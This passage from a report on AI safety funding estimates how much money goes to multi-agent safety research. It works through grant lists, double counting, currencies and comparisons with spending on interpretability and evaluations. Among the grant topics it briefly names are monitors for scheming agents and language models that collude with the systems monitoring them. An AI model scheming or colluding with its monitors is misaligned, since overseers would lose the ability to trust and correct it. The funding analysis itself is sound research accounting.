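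- "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks", from the Institute for Decentralized AI;
- "Analyzing the Emergent Role of Sanctioning in Regulating Multi-Agent LLM Systems", from the University of Toronto. Sanctioning usually means punishing those who break a rule, and an LLM is a large language model.

If all 11 grantees received the same amount, the two grants total

$5,000,000 × 2 ÷ 11 ≈ $909,000.

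The fund's requests for proposals (RFPs) help show how wrong this could be. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents limited each project to $500,000 and one year. The fund's *RFPs* (2024) on cybersecurity and biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project.

The titles of both multi-agent grants fit the agent call best, because it covered research on oversight and on unexpected behaviour in complex agents. If both grants came through that call, they total at most $1 million. The equal-split estimate is close to that maximum, so any large error would be an overestimate.

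The size of the error depends on the other nine grants. Five look like biosecurity or cybersecurity projects, and three could have come through either kind of call. The ninth, Apollo Research's work on monitors for scheming agents, fits the agent call. The table assumes a total of exactly $5 million.

| Assumption | The two grants together |
|---|---|
| Both received the agent call's maximum | $1.00m |
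| All 11 grants were equal | $0.91m |
| Eight biosecurity and cybersecurity grants averaged $475,000, and the other three were equal | $0.80m |
| Five biosecurity and cybersecurity grants received $600,000, and the other six were equal | $0.67m |
| Eight biosecurity and cybersecurity grants received $600,000, and the other three were equal | $0.13m |

The last row is unlikely because it assumes that eight teams received the maximum their calls allowed while each agent team got about $67,000. The published limits allow an even lower figure, since the other nine grants could have used up the whole $5 million. A sensible entry is $0.9 million, with a working range of $0.7 million to $1 million.

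Classification could change the narrow count by more than that. The Institute for Decentralized AI planned to spend its first year mostly on the security of decentralised AI systems. If its grant turns out to fund agent security, the grant moves to the wide count and the narrow estimate halves to about $0.45 million.

Asking either grantee how much it received would narrow the range most. If Toronto had received $300,000, for example, the two grants could total no more than $800,000. The total for the agent call would also help. Tax returns are a less certain source because the fund changed hands. The Meridian Institute ran it first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. A search for the payments would need to cover both organisations' returns, though the public versions would not name a Canadian university.

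This cohort's share of multi-agent grants, 18 per cent by number, is not a good estimate for other funders. It is probably higher than usual because one of the calls behind the cohort was specifically about AI agents. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) technical AI safety team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Eighteen per cent of $150 million would be $27 million, over seven times the total of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 17 published grants.

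### What private funders' records disclose

Small errors in the estimate matter most for Coefficient Giving, because one per cent of its technical AI safety grants for 2025 is $1.5 million, more than the estimated total for the AI Safety Fund's two projects.

Open Philanthropy's database lists the title, recipient, subject area, amount and date of each grant, but some titles are vague. It lists an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin as "AI Safety Research". One leader of the GlossoGen project, which studies private languages between agents, works there, but nothing in the title connects the grant to him.

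Recipients' own announcements are sometimes more informative. Three examples show what they can add.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities of Waterloo and Carleton | $412,500 | Systems that coordinate several agents | Wide |
| Ohio State University | Over $800,000 | Three subjects, one of them collusion | Wide, in part |
| InterACT Lab, Berkeley | $834,400 | AI agents that work with and around people | Wide, doubtful |

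The first grant fails the principals test because one company controls every agent, although the project sounds like multi-agent safety. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) gives the example of an insurance company that automates underwriting, customer service and claims. The researchers will train the coordinating system on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, so that it learns rules nobody has written down.

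The Ohio State figure comes from TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), a page from one of the university's institutes. The figure covers several awards for work on failures of generalisation, unintended behaviour by agents, and language models that collude with the systems monitoring them. Only the third subject is clearly about interaction between AI systems, though one company would usually control both the model and its monitor. An equal split among the three subjects would give that one about $270,000.

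The Berkeley figure combines two payments for the same laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) records $775,000 for the university, and Open Philanthropy gave another $59,400 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A search for the university's name alone could miss the second payment.

Together the three examples would add at most about $2 million to the wide count and nothing to the narrow one. A full search of the database could find more, so the funder's entry in the narrow count should be "unknown" rather than zero.

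The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, publishes exact sums but almost no purposes. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators helped to recommend $34.33 million of grants for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, to make. The stated purpose of each listed grant is "general support" of an organisation or of a named team or project. No recipient has "multi-agent" in its name, but at least six could plausibly use some of the money for multi-agent work.

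| Recipient | Recommended outright | Matching pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | $20,000 | $994,000 | $1,014,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $400,000 | $306,000 | $706,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | – | $200,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $175,000 | – | $175,000 |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | $50,000 | $51,000 | $101,000 |
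| Modeling Cooperation | $40,000 | $26,000 | $66,000 |
| **Total** | **$885,000** | **$1,377,000** | **$2,262,000** |

A recipient gets its matching pledge only if it raises money elsewhere by a deadline. The Alignment in Complex Systems group chose a match of $1.50 for every outside dollar, so it had to raise $204,000 by the end of 2025 to claim its full $306,000. PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 by June 2026. The announcement gives only the maximum pledges, which make up 61 per cent of the table's total, and not the amounts these groups finally received.

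The $885,000 does not all go to multi-agent work either, because general support pays for everything an organisation does. A recipient could estimate the multi-agent share from staff time. If a third of the Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers worked on harm between agents, about $67,000 of its $200,000 would count. Without a staff-time estimate, the whole grant should stay outside the narrow count, with a note that part of it may belong there.

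Grants are easier to classify when they are restricted to a subject. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation funds a cooperative AI track within the PIBBSS fellowship, so its payment clearly belongs at least in the wide count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for PIBBSS is many times larger but does not specify a subject. The Foresight Institute's $175,000 is even harder to trace because Foresight makes its own grants.

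The Long-Term Future Fund describes each grant's purpose in one line. The ARM Fund, a newer fund for reducing risks from AI, has published a list of AI safety grants that its team recommended under the Long-Term Future Fund. One grant, $231,608 for surveys about AI governance and forecasting, clearly belongs in neither count. Another gave David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at the University of Cambridge $200,000 for computing resources, but the one-line purpose isn't enough to tell whether the group used them for multi-agent experiments.

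The list also predates the ARM Fund's first grants, which were planned for early 2024, so it doesn't show what the Long-Term Future Fund has supported recently. That fund's entry should be "unknown" in both counts until someone has read each of its later grants.

Schmidt Sciences discloses less about its general programme. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announces 27 projects on methods for testing and evaluating language models but doesn't give a sum for each. The average is about $370,000. The projects also have access to computing from the Center for AI Safety and to OpenAI's models, and the $10 million may not include the value of either.

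An average is a poor guide to the size of a single grant, as two Schmidt Sciences awards at Ohio State show. TDAI lists them at $500,000 and $92,364 but doesn't name the programme that funded them. If a multi-agent project had received one of these awards, the average would understate the larger by about a quarter, or be four times the smaller. The announcement identifies no multi-agent project among the 27, so the programme's entry is "unknown" in both counts.

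Of these funders, only Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding donor, has a large sum that clearly belongs in the narrow count. According to the EA Forum, it promised $3 million to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The lab has already passed the purpose test, but it may not have received all of the money.

The donor's more recent grants are harder to classify. EA Forum lists three aims: reducing catastrophic risks from conflict (for example, through cooperative AI), preventing misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk, which does some work in the wide count, and the Institute for Law and AI, whose name does not suggest multi-agent research. If the donor's roughly $30 million of grants in 2025 included that year's instalment for the Cooperative AI Foundation, about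 $27 million went elsewhere. If a tenth of that funded multi-agent research, it would add $2.7 million to the narrow count, so a complete grant list could change that count considerably. The count should exclude the donor's investments in Anthropic, because they are share purchases rather than research grants.

### Keywords, descriptions and recipients

Searching titles for keywords is the quickest way to classify a long list of grants, but the result depends heavily on the keyword. In the AI Safety Fund's second cohort, "multi-agent" matches two projects and "agent" matches five. Using "agent" raises the equal-split estimate from $0.9 million to $2.3 million, but the three extra projects test or monitor individual agents.

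The same search works less well on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. Searching for "agent" returns three grants totaling $384,000, two to the Agent Foundations Field Network and one to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. These are probably false matches, because agent foundations is mostly theory about what an agent is and how it reasons. The search also misses the Center on Long-Term Risk. Even the title of a relevant project may not contain the word, as with *Emergent Norms for Sustainable Cooperation*, which passed all three tests.

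Reading descriptions corrects many of these errors. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supports a project by Gillian Hadfield called "Advancing AI alignment through debate and shared normative reasoning". The title doesn't suggest multiple agents, but according to the description, she will assess and improve agents' reasoning about norms in a multi-agent reinforcement learning setting. A keyword search of descriptions would find the project, but a reader would notice that its main aim is to align AI with human values. It is safer to put the project in the wide count unless the resulting papers focus on harm between agents.

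Readers can still disagree about a grant's purpose, and a description may be out of date because applicants usually write it before the research begins. It helps to have two people classify the grants separately and publish the cases where they disagree. Grants described only as "general support" will still be hard to classify.

Only recipients can supply missing sums or say how they divided an unrestricted grant. But some won't reply, and others may have a reason to apply the multi-agent label too broadly. For instance, researchers seeking money have had more reason to describe earlier work as multi-agent since the $10 million joint call opened.

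A recipient can also combine several sources of money in one answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes a fellow who also works for the foundation as a research engineer and has a grant from Foresight. If asked how much support he receives for multi-agent research, he could reasonably add up his salary, fellowship and grant. Asking about one named grant at a time is safer, as is asking for facts: how much money arrived, how many AI agents the project studied, and whom those agents represented.

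The three methods work best in sequence. Suppose a funder has published 300 grants, and a keyword search of the descriptions picks out 20. A reader checks all 20, then reads a random sample of 60 from the other 280 and finds three that the search missed. The estimated number of missed grants is

3 ÷ 60 × 280 = 14.

Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 (a 95 per cent interval). A larger sample would narrow this range. The largest grants all need checking, whether or not they match a keyword, because missing one grant of $3 million changes the total more than missing ten of $50,000. The final step is to ask the recipients of the relevant grants for any missing amounts.

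### Research inside companies

None of these methods can find research that a company does with its own staff, such as Google DeepMind's paper "Distributional AGI Safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Schmidt Sciences names the paper as one of three that inspired the joint call. According to Schmidt Sciences, the paper considers what would happen if AGI emerged from a network of specialised systems instead of one powerful model. Each system would fall short of AGI on its own and have different tools, data and resources.

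The paper is clearly relevant to multi-agent safety, but the company's payroll is not a grant, so it doesn't appear in grant databases. A rough estimate would multiply the number of researchers by the share of a year each spent on the work and by the yearly cost of employing one. If five people each spent between 5 and 50 per cent of a year on a paper, and each cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the paper would have cost between $125,000 and $1.25 million, excluding computing. An author list gives only the number of researchers, so the estimate is too uncertain to add to a total of awards.

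Counting papers would also miss unpublished work, such as tests of how a company's products interact with a competitor's agents. Company research is therefore best listed by title beside the grant total, without a funding amount. But money that a company gives to outside researchers, such as Google's contributions to the AI Safety Fund and any share it pays of the joint call, belongs with the grants.

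A low grant total is therefore good evidence that university and nonprofit researchers have little money for multi-agent safety, but weak evidence that few people work on it. To judge how many people do, outsiders would need companies to disclose how much staff time they spend on the subject each year.

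## Adding the sums without counting money twice

Three large funding figures for this field add up to $88.2 million: $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, £49.8 million ($63.2 million at $1.27 to the pound) for ARIA's Scaling Trust, and $10 million for the joint call. But the multi-agent safety awards with a published amount total only about $3.8 million. Most of the difference comes from counting promised money as if it had already been awarded, and little of it from double counting.

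### One row for each funder

The table puts each sum in the column for its stage, so that nobody adds a promise to the awards it pays for.

| Funder or programme | Commitment or ceiling | Documented awards | Documented payments | Years covered | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15.0m | $4.2m | About $2.3m by the end of 2024 | 2021–2026 | Wide, with $0.8m also narrow |
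| Macroscopic Ventures, direct gift to Carnegie Mellon | $3.0m | $3.0m | Unknown | From 2021 | Narrow and wide |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | $63.2m | Nine, without sums | Unknown | Three years, from 2026 | Wide |
| Joint call | Up to $10.0m | None published | None published | One to two years, from late 2026 | Mostly narrow |
| Coefficient Giving, grants to Waterloo and Berkeley | $1.2m | $1.2m | Unknown | From 2025 | Wide |
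| AI Safety Fund, two projects | – | Two, without sums | Unknown | From 2025 | Narrow, one doubtful |
| Foresight Institute | – | Unknown | Unknown | 2024 | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | Unknown share of $34.3m | Unknown | Unknown | From 2025 | Unknown |

The foundation's $4.2 million consists of its 17 published grants ($3.7 million) and £362,170 of fellowships and smaller payments that appear only in its accounts.

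Three of the 17 grants, worth $831,000 in total, clearly pass the agents, principals and purpose tests: the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, Emergent Norms and the SIPRI study. Another five are doubtful, judging by the Cooperative AI Foundation's published descriptions.

| Recipient | Amount | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Tests how language models negotiate and deceive, but mainly in conversation with people |
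| Michigan | $347,424 | Measures how cooperative agents are, without naming a harm |
| Bonn | $189,200 | Studies agents that learn to cooperate without their designer intending it, which could include collusion |
| Uppsala | $63,983 | Measures AI systems' ability to coerce, but the main worry is misuse by people |
| University College London | $12,700 | Tests ways for one agent to steer how others learn, partly to avoid bad outcomes for all |

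Including all five would add $1.1 million to the narrow count. The other nine belong only in the wide count. They include a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another.

### Where the same money appears twice

The joint call may overlap with both other headline figures. Google DeepMind says that the call also advances the mission of Scaling Trust and of two Schmidt Sciences programmes, so some partners may be paying from budgets they had already announced. The partners have not published their shares. The amount to subtract from the $88.2 million therefore ranges from $0, if ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation are paying with new money, to $10 million, if they are paying for the whole call from their existing budgets. The top of that range is unlikely because the other partners would then be contributing nothing. An equal split among the five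 organisations would make the overlap $4 million, but there is no evidence for one.

The foundation's $15 million may also include its donor's $3 million gift to Carnegie Mellon. That is unlikely, but a cautious total should allow for it.

Regranting causes a different kind of error. The foundation's awards come out of its donor's commitment, so adding the $4.2 million of awards to the $15 million counts that money twice. The donor has also changed its name more than once, so someone working from old documents could list $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures and $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures as three donations. Adding the foundation's awards would bring the total to almost $42 million, although the donor promised $15 million.

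The Alignment Project's funding is also easy to count twice. The UK AI Security Institute's total of £27 million already includes the £15 million from the launch. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* makes clear that the total also includes OpenAI's contribution. Adding the launch funding, the new total and OpenAI's £5.6 million would wrongly give £47.6 million.

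Money can also be counted twice when recipients share a grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a single grant of $450,000 to the University of Washington and Berkeley, and its accounts show £176,713 for each university. If both universities announced the full $450,000, adding their announcements would give double the actual amount.

Counting each sum at only one point in the chain avoids double counting. For promises, that point is the first donor. For awards, it is the last funder to choose the project, because only that funder's description shows what the money is for.

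### Four totals

| | Promised money | Documented awards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | $13.8m | $3.8m |
| Wide count | $79.5m–$92.5m | $8.4m |

The narrow figure for promises is the sum of the joint call's ceiling, the gift to Carnegie Mellon and the foundation's three clear grants. It leaves out the rest of the foundation's $15 million, because nobody can classify projects that the foundation hasn't yet chosen. It also counts every award from the joint call as passing the three tests, which is generous. The joint-call overlap doesn't affect this figure, because any share the foundation pays will come from money it hasn't yet awarded.

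The next table starts from the three headlines and shows how far each correction moves the total.

| Step | Change | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three headlines | – | $88.2m |
| Add the gift to Carnegie Mellon and the two Coefficient Giving grants | +$4.2m | $92.5m |
| Remove any part of the joint call that comes from the other two headline budgets | $0 to −$10.0m | $82.5m–$92.5m |
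| Remove the gift, in case the $15 million included it | $0 to −$3.0m | $79.5m–$92.5m |
| Keep only awards with a published sum | −$71.1m to −$84.1m | $8.4m |
| Drop awards outside the narrow count | −$4.6m | $3.8m |

Counting only awards, rather than promises, lowers the total by at least five times as much as removing both overlaps. ARIA's budget accounts for $63.2 million of that reduction, and some of that could be added back once ARIA publishes what its nine teams received. Based on the grant sizes in its call, they will get between $2.0 million and $18.5 million in total. Adding that range, the AI Safety Fund's two projects (about $0.9 million) and the collusion work at Ohio State (about $0.3 million) would raise the wide count of awards to between $11.6 million and $28.1 million. The narrow count would rise only to about $4.7 million, because it would add only the AI Safety Fund projects.

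Some of the promised money will not go to research grants. Between July 2021 and December 2024, grants made up 69 per cent of the Cooperative AI Foundation's spending. ARIA's budget includes about $12.7 million for building and running the Arena.

The narrow count of awards depends heavily on one gift. Without the $3 million for Carnegie Mellon, it falls to $0.8 million. Emailing the laboratory to ask how much of the gift has arrived would do more to make this total reliable than checking all the foundation's smaller grants.

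### From totals to yearly rates

A five-year grant pays for less work per year than a one-year grant of the same size. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant lists give the years each project runs, so a reader can divide each award equally among those years. For example, the $500,000 for Carnegie Mellon, listed as 2021–2025, becomes $100,000 a year.

| Year | All of the sum in the grant's first year | Sum spread over the grant's years | Narrow part of the spread sum |
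|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $711,000 | $170,000 | $100,000 |
| 2022 | $0 | $170,000 | $100,000 |
| 2023 | $910,000 | $505,000 | $100,000 |
| 2024 | $1,879,000 | $1,271,000 | $198,000 |
| 2025 | $196,000 | $1,180,000 | $235,000 |
| 2026 | None published | $346,000 | $98,000 |

A further $53,000 falls in 2027. The table covers the 17 published grants and leaves out the fellowships and the direct gift.

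Funding fell 90 per cent between 2024 and 2025 by the first method and 7 per cent by the second. The second figure is closer to what researchers experienced, because most of the teams funded in 2023 and 2024 were still at work. It is only approximate, since the lists give years but not months, and a grant marked "2024–2025" might have lasted 12 months or 24.

Support from these grants rose more than sevenfold from 2021 to 2024. With the gift to Carnegie Mellon included, it rose only about 2.4-fold, from $0.77 million to $1.87 million. This assumes the laboratory received the gift in equal parts over the same five years as the foundation's grant.

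The drop in 2026 is mostly due to missing data. The figures come from lists that the foundation last updated in July 2025, and they don't include any money from the joint call or ARIA's first awards.

Promised money has grown much faster. Spread over 2021 to 2026, the foundation's $15 million comes to $2.5 million a year. Scaling Trust adds $21.1 million a year if ARIA spends its budget evenly over three years, and the joint call adds up to $5 million a year if its projects last two. Promised funding therefore rose from $2.5 million a year in 2021 to between $23.6 million and $28.6 million a year in late 2026, a nine- to elevenfold increase. The range depends on how much of the joint call's money is already counted in the other two sums. So far, almost all of the increase consists of budgets and funding ceilings.

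Neither new programme will spend its money evenly over time. According to *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice on a Northern Irish business website, tooling projects last three to 12 months, so a team could use up a £2 million grant within a year. ARIA also allows renewals, so a larger sum for the same team in a later list may be the new total, not an additional award. For the joint call, Schmidt Sciences' published terms limit projects to two years, but an answer to applicants on the same page mentions funding over about three. Over three years, $10 million averages about $3.3 million a year.

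### Currencies and financial years

Suppose a British charity offers a university $300,000 in November 2026, when a pound is worth $1.25. The project runs through 2027 and 2028. The charity pays half in January 2027, when the pound is still worth $1.25, and half in January 2028, when it is worth $1.35.

| Method | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant expense in the accounts | £240,000 | £0 | £0 | £240,000 |
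| Payments | £0 | £120,000 | £111,111 | £231,111 |
| Award spread over the project | £0 | £120,000 | £120,000 | £240,000 |

All three rows describe the same $300,000. The charity records the missing £8,889 as an exchange gain because it needed fewer pounds than expected to make the second payment. If its financial year ended in June, the offer and the first payment would both fall in the year to June 2027, and anyone compiling a table by calendar year would have to guess how to split that year.

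Exchange rates have affected the real accounts more than this. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes currency gains and losses in its total expenditure, with a loss of £75,637 in 2023 and a gain of £38,918 in 2024. The change from a loss to a gain accounts for almost a fifth of the £613,370 fall in total expenditure between those years. It didn't affect how much any researcher received, which is another reason to count grants instead of total spending.

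Exchange rates can differ even within one news story. Business Today converts the Alignment Project's £27 million to $34 million, a rate of $1.26 to the pound. It also reports OpenAI's contribution as $7.5 million, which the British government gives as £5.6 million, a rate of $1.34. At $1.34, Scaling Trust's budget would be $66.7 million instead of $63.2 million. That $3.5 million difference is nearly as large as the foundation's 17 published grants combined.

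A good table shows each award in its original currency beside the converted sum. The best exchange rate for a single award is the one on the day of the offer. For a combined total, one stated rate is better because others can check it more easily, provided the author also shows how the total changes at a higher and a lower rate.

### Checking a published total

These questions will expose most of the errors that matter:

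- Does each figure record a commitment, a ceiling, an award or a payment, and does the author add different kinds together?
- What must a grant be about to count, and does the author list the doubtful ones?
- Does the money in one row come from another row, for instance from a donor to a charity that makes its own grants?
- If several funders share a call, does the total include it once, with a range for any overlap with their other budgets?
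- Could two donors be the same organisation under different names, or two sums the same promise in different currencies?
- Which years does the total cover, and how does it treat grants that last longer than one?
- What exchange rate did the author use, and from what date?
- Do awards without a published amount appear as unknown, or has the author entered zero or the whole budget?
- How much of the total depends on its largest row? In the $88.2 million, ARIA's budget is 72 per cent.

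## Comparing the total with spending on interpretability and evaluations

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That is almost as much as the $8.4 million in documented awards since 2021 under the wide count. The comparison is rough because it sets money spent against money awarded. In grants alone, evaluations have received 9 to 13 times as much as multi-agent work under the wide count, and 19 to 30 times as much under the narrow one.

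Interpretability spending is harder to judge because the records probably omit most of it. The documented grants are about twice the narrow count and roughly equal to the wide count.

These ratios leave out company salaries. They also leave out venture capital, because investors expect a return, and the budgets of government institutes, which spend much of their money on their own staff.

### Interpretability: few labelled grants, large investments

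The largest dedicated interpretability grant with a published sum is the $9 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets American researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The government did not legally commit the full amount at the start. The committed sum began at $1,609,400 and has since risen to $6,191,643, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award data. Either $6.2 million or $9 million is a reasonable figure to use when adding up awards.

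*A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong with its own dataset of grants up to June 2026, finds only $1.04 million in other interpretability grants. With the NSF award, that makes $7.2 million to $10.0 million.

The true figure is almost certainly higher, because large funders support interpretability through programmes that also cover other topics. Open Philanthropy (2025) planned to spend $40 million on proposals in 21 areas of technical safety. An equal split would give each area about $1.9 million, but the funder starred its favourite topics and set a high bar for the others, so the split was probably uneven.

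Schmidt Sciences also has a call for interpretability research. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice for the university's researchers, lists awards of $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. The smallest award equals the largest in the lower tier of the joint multi-agent call. The notice does not give a total, but ten awards would cost $3 million to $10 million. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* describes the programme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment if it finds better ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in models. One of the call's questions is when more truthful AI would improve the results of multi-agent systems, so some grants could belong to both fields.

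Investors' funding for interpretability far exceeds these grants. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says the second round valued the company at $1.25 billion. The combined $200 million is at least 20 times the documented grants, but it also pays for a commercial product. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the first round would support both research and Ember, the company's interpretability platform.

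In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The acquisition price would not count as research funding, because the money would go to Goodfire's shareholders.

There is no comparable investment figure for multi-agent safety. The LessWrong essay mentions Softmax, an organisation working on multi-agent alignment, but not how much it has raised.

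### Evaluations: at least $73 million in grants

The lower total below includes only grants whose main purpose is evaluation. The higher total adds grants that pay for evaluations along with other work.

| Grants | Amount | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The Audacious Project, for METR and RAND | $38.0m | Lower and higher |
| Open Philanthropy, benchmarks for AI agents | $25.0m | Lower and higher |
| Schmidt Sciences, 27 projects on testing and evaluation | $10.0m | Lower and higher |
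| Coefficient Giving, to Epoch AI | $31.9m | Higher only |
| AI Safety Fund, minus its two multi-agent projects | $8.3m | Higher only |
| **Lower total** | **$73.0m** | |
| **Higher total** | **$113.2m** | |

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the $38 million as the approximate sum raised for Canary, a project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share is about $17 million. Its 2024 tax return reports $13.6 million in contributions from all donors, so at least $3.4 million of that share must belong to another year or appear in another organisation's accounts.

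The $25 million figure for benchmarks comes second-hand from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which cites Open Philanthropy. It is worth checking against the sum of the individual grants in the funder's database before relying on it. Without that $25 million, the lower total would still be about 13 times the narrow count and 6 times the wide one.

Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That grant alone is about six times the narrow count. The $31.9 million in the table also includes $8.5 million from April 2025 and two smaller grants, but not $2.74 million for tracking data centres. General support could pay for forecasting as well as benchmarks, so the lower total excludes all of the Epoch money.

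METR's income has no separate row because much of it comes from funders that a count might already include. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations among its sources, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, which could be worth a great deal and is not included in any grant total.

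METR's spending has probably grown since 2024. Its net assets at the end of that year equal the year's surplus, which suggests that it had only just begun to keep its own accounts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes more hiring, funded by donors.

Funding for Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, has become harder to count. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was turning from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It had raised an undisclosed amount from investors, including Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding donor. The same donor's money therefore now reaches both fields, through a grant to the foundation and a purchase of shares in Apollo. Donors will still support some of Apollo's research, and those grants should be counted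 if the donors publish them.

### Government budgets in Britain

The British science department planned £66 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four (DSIT, 2025). Scaling Trust, ARIA's programme on security between agents, has a budget of £49.8 million, which would be £16.6 million a year if ARIA spent it evenly over three years. AISI's £60 million a year is 3.6 times that.

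Besides evaluating models, AISI runs the Alignment Project and makes grants for resilience to AI-related risks, so its budget overstates what Britain spends on evaluations. But Scaling Trust would be larger than AISI's spending on evaluations only if evaluations took up less than 28 per cent of the £60 million.

These comparisons all use the wide count. Under the narrow count, Britain has no dedicated programme to compare with AISI, and at most one of Scaling Trust's first nine grants qualifies.

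The difference between the two budgets may shrink. DSIT says AISI's allocation is meant to maintain its current operations, and a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise. ARIA's total budget is due to grow from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. Scaling Trust's budget is about 6 per cent of what ARIA expects to receive in the three years from April 2026, so the agency could afford a second programme of the same kind.

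### Ratios under both counts

The next table shows the ratio of documented grants in each larger field to the multi-agent total, using four versions of that total. The rows with estimates also include awards whose amounts are not public, such as ARIA's first nine grants.

| Multi-agent total | Evaluations ($73m–$113m) | Interpretability ($7.2m–$10.0m) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, documented: $3.8m | 19–30 times | 1.9–2.6 times |
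| Narrow, with estimates: $4.7m | 15–24 times | 1.5–2.1 times |
| Wide, documented: $8.4m | 9–13 times | 0.9–1.2 times |
| Wide, with estimates: $11.6m–$28.1m | 3–10 times | 0.3–0.9 times |

Evaluation funding is higher in every row. The comparison makes multi-agent funding look relatively high, because most of the $3.8 million is a gift promised to Carnegie Mellon's laboratory in 2021, while the evaluation grants date from 2024 or later. Without the 2021 awards, the narrow count would be about $0.3 million.

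The comparison with interpretability supports a much weaker conclusion. Interpretability is ahead under the narrow count, but not under the wide count once the estimates are included. Money from mixed programmes could easily change that result. If interpretability received a tenth of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants for 2025 (over $150 million), the interpretability total would rise to between $22 million and $25 million, about six times the documented narrow count and nearly three times the wide one. Some of the $150 million may also have gone to multi-agent work, so a firm comparison would require classifying that funder's grants.

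### How existing tallies sort the money

*A genealogy of AI safety* is the most detailed attempt to sort the field's funding by research area. It records 79 grants, worth $763.6 million, and assigns most of them a single research direction. The essay charts papers on multi-agent work, but its grant data leaves out the main funders of that work. Neither the Cooperative AI Foundation nor Macroscopic Ventures is among the 20 funders it lists, whose grants add up to the full $763.6 million.

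Adding the documented awards would mix grants with the planned budgets of government institutes, so multi-agent work's share of the total would be misleading. That share would be about 0.5 per cent under the narrow count and 1.1 per cent under the wide one.

That mixture matters most for evaluations, where the essay gives a total of $96.7 million:

| Source | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
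| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5m | Government budget over five years |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7m | Government budget over four years |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0m | Grants |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0m | Government budget |
| European AI Office | $9.8m | Government budget |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2m | Grants |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5m | Grants |

Government budgets make up 79 per cent of the evaluations total, and grants only $20.7 million. Britain's institute isn't in the table because the author filed its $159 million under "field-building", along with fellowships and regranting funds. Moving it to evaluations would raise the total to about $256 million.

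The essay also counts all of the AI Safety Fund's money as spending on evaluations, including the fund's two multi-agent grants. Adding a separate multi-agent total to the essay's evaluations figure would count those two grants twice.

The author concludes that interpretability receives 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its funding, but the funding total omits the grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric. Including it lowers the figure to between four and five times.

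*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, covers 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for money and sorts them by cause area based on their websites. It shows how funding for AI compares with funding for causes such as biosecurity, but not how much of the AI funding went to multi-agent work.

Funders' categories can also obscure spending on multi-agent safety. The research agenda for Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme has three aims. One covers both multi-agent risks and the oversight of systems more capable than people, and another includes better evaluations. Schmidt Sciences offers up to $5 million for a single project under the programme, half the maximum for the whole joint call. One large award could therefore noticeably change the multi-agent total, but a list of grants by programme wouldn't show that the money went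 to multi-agent work.

### What experts would fund

Money shows what funders chose, and expert surveys can show whether researchers would have chosen differently. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and scored each area within them from 1 to 5 on two statements:

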